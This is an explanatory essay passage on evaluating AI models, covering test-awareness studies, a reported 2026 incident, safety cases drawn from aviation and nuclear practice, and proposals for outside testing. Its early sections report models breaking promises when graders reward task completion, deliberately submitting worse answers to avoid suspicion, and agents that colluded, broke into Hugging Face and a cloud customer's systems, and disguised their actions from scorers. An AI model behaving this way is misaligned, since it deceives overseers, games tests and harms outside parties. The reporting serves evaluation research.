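For a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

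| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching from the second set of beliefs to the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version and roughly doubled them for the early version. The late version's 87% rate under the first set of beliefs was close to its rate before it had learned from any documents. A safety test that visibly rewarded honesty might therefore have recorded a rate near 9% and missed the model's usual behaviour.

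The method also gave the expected result on models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. In a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. A released model would also have gone through safety training, which may reduce the effect. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that this training could partly teach a model what graders want to see.

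### What models say about their graders

Some models' written reasoning mentions the grader. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, this happened in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two of the o3 versions. Their final action was aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, so in at least 7% they acted this way although their reasoning didn't mention the grader.

Anthropic found something similar by monitoring the numbers inside a model as it works. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. These rates measure attention to a grader, which is not quite the same as suspecting a safety test.

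Awareness of being tested can also lower a score, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve secret data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran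 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break using the intended flaw. Agents given these targets looked for other ways to pass. They soon found a way to produce the secret data without breaking into anything, but they expected a scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained that way. The Decoder had earlier reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to get past, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

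The test results were badly compromised. A correct answer no longer showed that an agent had used the flaw. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed contained actions the agents had disguised. These were small and obvious trials, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The runs had also stopped being independent, which the usual error bars require. If the results of *n* runs have an average correlation of *r*, they contain about as much information as

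n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent runs. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Hugging Face had no part in the test, but the agents accessed several of its private database records and code repositories and shared them with one another. They also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

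A quality team would have removed the impossible tasks before using the benchmark. It would also have treated the earlier incidents as deviations. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June and caused an outage there on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the access fault and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Investigating why the agents kept seeking access, as well as how, might have delayed the restart.

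METR's investigation also depended on an imperfect tool. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to help read it. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

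If models behave differently when they recognise a test, one remedy is to make tests look more like real work. A lab could check a test's realism, much as the clinic checks a thermometer, by mixing test transcripts with records of real use and having the model rank them by how likely each is to be a test. The lab could score the ranking by AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the model can't tell tests from real use, and the lab could set a limit in advance, such as 0.6. It would have to repeat the check for each new model. If a model hid its ability to recognise the test, the test would look more realistic than it was.

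Making a test more realistic can also make it harder to contain. A realistic task may need a working internet connection and access to other people's files, which a misbehaving agent could use to harm people outside the test. Removing that access protects them but gives the agent another clue that it is being tested.

Monitoring models in use avoids the problem of imitation because the tasks are real. Automated review of transcripts can find cheating that people then confirm. NIST did this with records from several agent benchmarks, but it describes its figures as detections and warns that it may have missed some cases. Reports from users are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified incidents, which a language model sorted by type and severity, rating 121 as severe. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed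 in the same period, so the incident rate can't be calculated. Users can also report only the misconduct they notice.

A model that infers that software is monitoring its work may also treat the monitor as another grader, behaving well only in the work it thinks is monitored. The July agents tried to alter the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which helped METR establish their motives. OpenAI tries not to train models on that reasoning, and METR suggests this may be why the agents didn't disguise it more. Other agents may be more likely to hide their reasoning.

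METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Drug factories handle deviations similarly. This process can prevent a repeat, but only if someone notices the first incident.

### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic found internal patterns in Claude Fable 5 that differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and those that were harder. When researchers suppressed the pattern that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the pattern affected the model's behaviour.

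It is hard to know how often such a detector misses the tendency it is meant to detect, as with tests for dangerous abilities. Researchers can build models with a known tendency, as Højmark and colleagues did, but a tendency added with a little extra training may be easier to find than one that developed over a long training run.

Training on invented documents has a similar weakness when the result is negative. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the results became reliable. If a new model showed no reward-seeking, they could not be sure whether it had none or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. They also doubt that the method will keep working, because a more capable model may notice that someone has altered its beliefs and hide its real preferences.

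## Safety cases: an argument in place of a pass mark

No single test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it will behave in use as it did during the test. A lab that wants to release a model therefore has to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft face a similar problem, and they write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

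A safety case looks like a way to settle the dispute between the two professions, because a quality professional's signed protocol and an engineer's test score can both serve as evidence in the same argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Until the 1970s, British safety rules mostly listed the precautions each industry had to take, and the authorities added more after each accident. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, keeping such rules up to date with technology was impractical. A safety case instead requires the operator to work out what could go wrong and argue that the risks are under control. British law required safety cases for nuclear plants from 1965 and extended the requirement to offshore platforms in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

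A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly on reconnaissance missions". The people writing the case divide this claim into sub-claims, and divide those again until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also state their assumptions, including where and how people will use the system. An independent reviewer then looks for faults. Britain's Ministry of Defence both operates military aircraft and regulates them, so it keeps its regulator separate from the people who write the safety cases.

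According to the manual, an argument needs supporting evidence, and evidence is unexplained without an argument. A benchmark score in a press release is usually unexplained, because nobody has set out why it shows that the model is fit for a particular use.

A safety case can include pass marks as evidence, but somebody still has to judge whether the whole argument is convincing. This makes the format flexible but also easier to manipulate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) warns inspectors about authors who make an unsupported assumption early and later treat it as fact, and about expert judgement that nearly always favours the plant. Inspectors should assume that a plant is unsafe until someone proves it safe.

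### A small safety case for a language model

Suppose a lab wants to argue that its new model gives no meaningful help to people without security training who try to break into a small company's network. The lab counts help as meaningful if it raises their chance of success within a week by five percentage points or more, compared with using a search engine alone. The claim covers only the model as the lab provides it, for the next six months.

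The top claim depends on four sub-claims, and each profession would support them differently:

| Sub-claim | Machine learning engineer's evidence | Quality professional's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the ways the model could help | Open-ended probing by security experts | A hazard analysis that works back from a break-in and lists what the tests leave out |
| Novices do little better with the model | Results of a trial, with error bars | A protocol and pass mark approved before the trial, and a record of deviations |
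| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Runs with better prompts, more tools and more attempts | Proof that the same trial detects help from a model known to give it |
| The public gets the model that was tested | A comparison of both versions' scores | Change control, with retesting after updates |

For the trial, 300 volunteers attack a copy of the network with a search engine and the model, and another 300 use a search engine alone. Twelve succeed in the first group and six in the second, a difference of two percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the upper 95% confidence limit is

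2.0 + (1.645 × 1.39) ≈ 4.3 points.

This is below five, so the model passes.

A month later, an outside researcher finds that the model does far better with a free program that makes it retry after each error. This casts doubt on the claim that testers drew out the model's full ability, and also on the trial, because the twelve successes came from a model without the program. The hazard analysis and the change records are still sound, but the top claim is no longer supported because it needs all four sub-claims.

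Other doubts would affect the argument differently. If someone found a kind of attack that the hazard analysis had missed, the trial result would still be correct for the attacks it covered. If the lab had updated the model without retesting it, the result would apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

A rough calculation shows how much one weak sub-claim matters. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each sub-claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is

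0.95^4 ≈ 81%.

Even if the doubts are related, the chance that all four claims are true is at least 80%, because four 5% chances of error add up to no more than 20%. But if the reviewer is only 60% sure that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that chance can't exceed 60%, however good the other evidence is. These percentages are judgements. The safety case lets a reader see which one the release depends on, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

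If the model fails the trial, the lab could instead argue that the model could cause harm but its safeguards prevent it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides templates for this argument and for the argument that a system cannot cause serious harm, which in its strongest form holds "regardless of how it is modified or used". A developer relying on safeguards must also show that nobody will remove them or steal the model's weights. The safeguards argument is legitimate, but a quality professional would want the failed trial to stay on record. A lab that keeps rewriting its argument until one version permits release is doing something close to testing into compliance.

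### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed. The fuel valve and the duct both worked as designed and would have passed verification, but placing them close together created the danger.

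The aircraft already had a safety case, which should have identified this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had produced it between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the Review's text as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of its errors:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
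|---|---|
| The bay where the fire broke out had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation lowered the surface temperature of the ducts | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

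Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. If the leak rate was meant to cover a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's summary, which describes how the errors went uncorrected. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the duct, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. The ministry's team later rated that fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Everyone assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

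Following the ordinary rules of either profession would have exposed much of this. Annex 15 requires a drug maker to check its installed equipment against the drawings, and a similar check would have shown that the bay had no fire suppression. A quality team would have treated the open hazards as reasons to withhold release. A machine learning engineer would have compared the predicted leak rate with the maintenance records. But the Nimrod team did not follow the rules it already had, including its own safety management plan.

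Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. The Review concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called them "invaluable" but warned that they tend to become self-fulfilling, because their writers set out to argue that a system is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. Crews at the Nimrod's home base had not known that the aircraft had a safety case.

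The Review's conclusion relies on hindsight, as does the defence of SR 11-7 after JPMorgan's losses. In 2020, more than half a century after the nuclear industry adopted safety cases, the paper *Safety Cases* was still discussing which kinds of research could show whether they work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has published several critiques of the approach.

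The format therefore can't settle the dispute between the professions by itself. It allows both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't make anyone check that the evidence is true. QinetiQ was a separate company and could have requested the reports, yet it provided nothing like the effective challenge that bank regulators later asked for.

### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers adopt safety cases, but acknowledged that the methods were at an early stage and that developers and regulators would need more capacity to review the results. The UK's AISI took up the idea the same year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

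Most published examples are sketches and templates. AISI researchers helped produce one for a "cyber inability argument", which a developer could use to claim that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. One of its sub-claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel attack.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reviewed this template and similar work from a safety engineering viewpoint. They found the testing methods rigorous and thought the methods could form an important part of a safety evaluation. But they objected that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument to connect them. In the company network example, this would be like citing the twelve successes without explaining why the trial resembled a real attack.

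Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that developers write these arguments after finishing the model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights only confirm this. An AI safety case is often little more than a report that the developer looked for problems and found none. They want it to cover earlier decisions as well, such as changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons.

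This is good advice, but it is less useful for a language model than for an aircraft. Engineers choose where to put a fuel valve, whereas nobody at Anthropic designed Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. Records of careful training would be worth having, but a lab would still depend heavily on tests to find out what the model can do.

The York researchers also reject a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should adapt to its setting. Many quality professionals would probably prefer the fixed standard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases could harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

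This review covered published papers, so it could judge the method but not whether a lab's argument about a particular model was true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers do not give customers safety cases for their models either. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part of the work. A hospital that builds a product on a lab's model has to write its safety argument without one from the lab.

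Barrett and colleagues add that attacks on the systems used for assurance are themselves a risk. If an agent can alter the record of its own test, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026, every claim that relies on that record is in doubt.

### Proposals for required outside testing

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would make outside review compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the law would require tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the government could also block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

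Under this proposal, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a fee is a financial tie, and an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic therefore suggests a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping". This would address the incentive problem, but an assigned evaluator could still approve reports without reading them.

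Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would have to assess the risks of their models. California's SB 53 already contains some requirements of this kind.
- **Testing and auditing:** outsiders would test models and check the developers' work.
- **Embedded evaluators:** independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.
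- **Speed limits:** a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** the government could block risky training.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. They could help with the problem that the York reviewers faced, because someone with an employee's access can compare a safety case with the model itself. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could also see which arguments the lab tried and abandoned while writing the safety case.

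OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties listed in the proposal are steps that must be taken in order, and that the proposal doesn't state their prerequisites. For example, an audit is of little use until the auditors have agreed what to check.

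Critics suspect that such laws would mainly help the companies proposing them. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The concern is reasonable, because testing has fixed costs. A required review costing $5 million would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 10% to the cost of a $50 million one. Exempting cheaper models would help small companies, but some of those models may be dangerous too. The government could instead fund the tests with a levy on AI companies' revenue.

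In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different objection. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially with guidance from a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to keep Anthropic from choosing the tests or the evaluators, but not a reason to oppose outside testing, which would take some of these decisions away from the labs.

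It is unclear whether any of this will become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, and their party takes control of Congress in January.

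Evaluators would also need common methods, and international standards could provide some of them. The standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems. An existing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. These standards could make it easier to compare two labs' arguments and to notice when an argument is missing. They don't determine how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and a safety case could have the required structure and still list a fire suppression system that the aircraft doesn't have.
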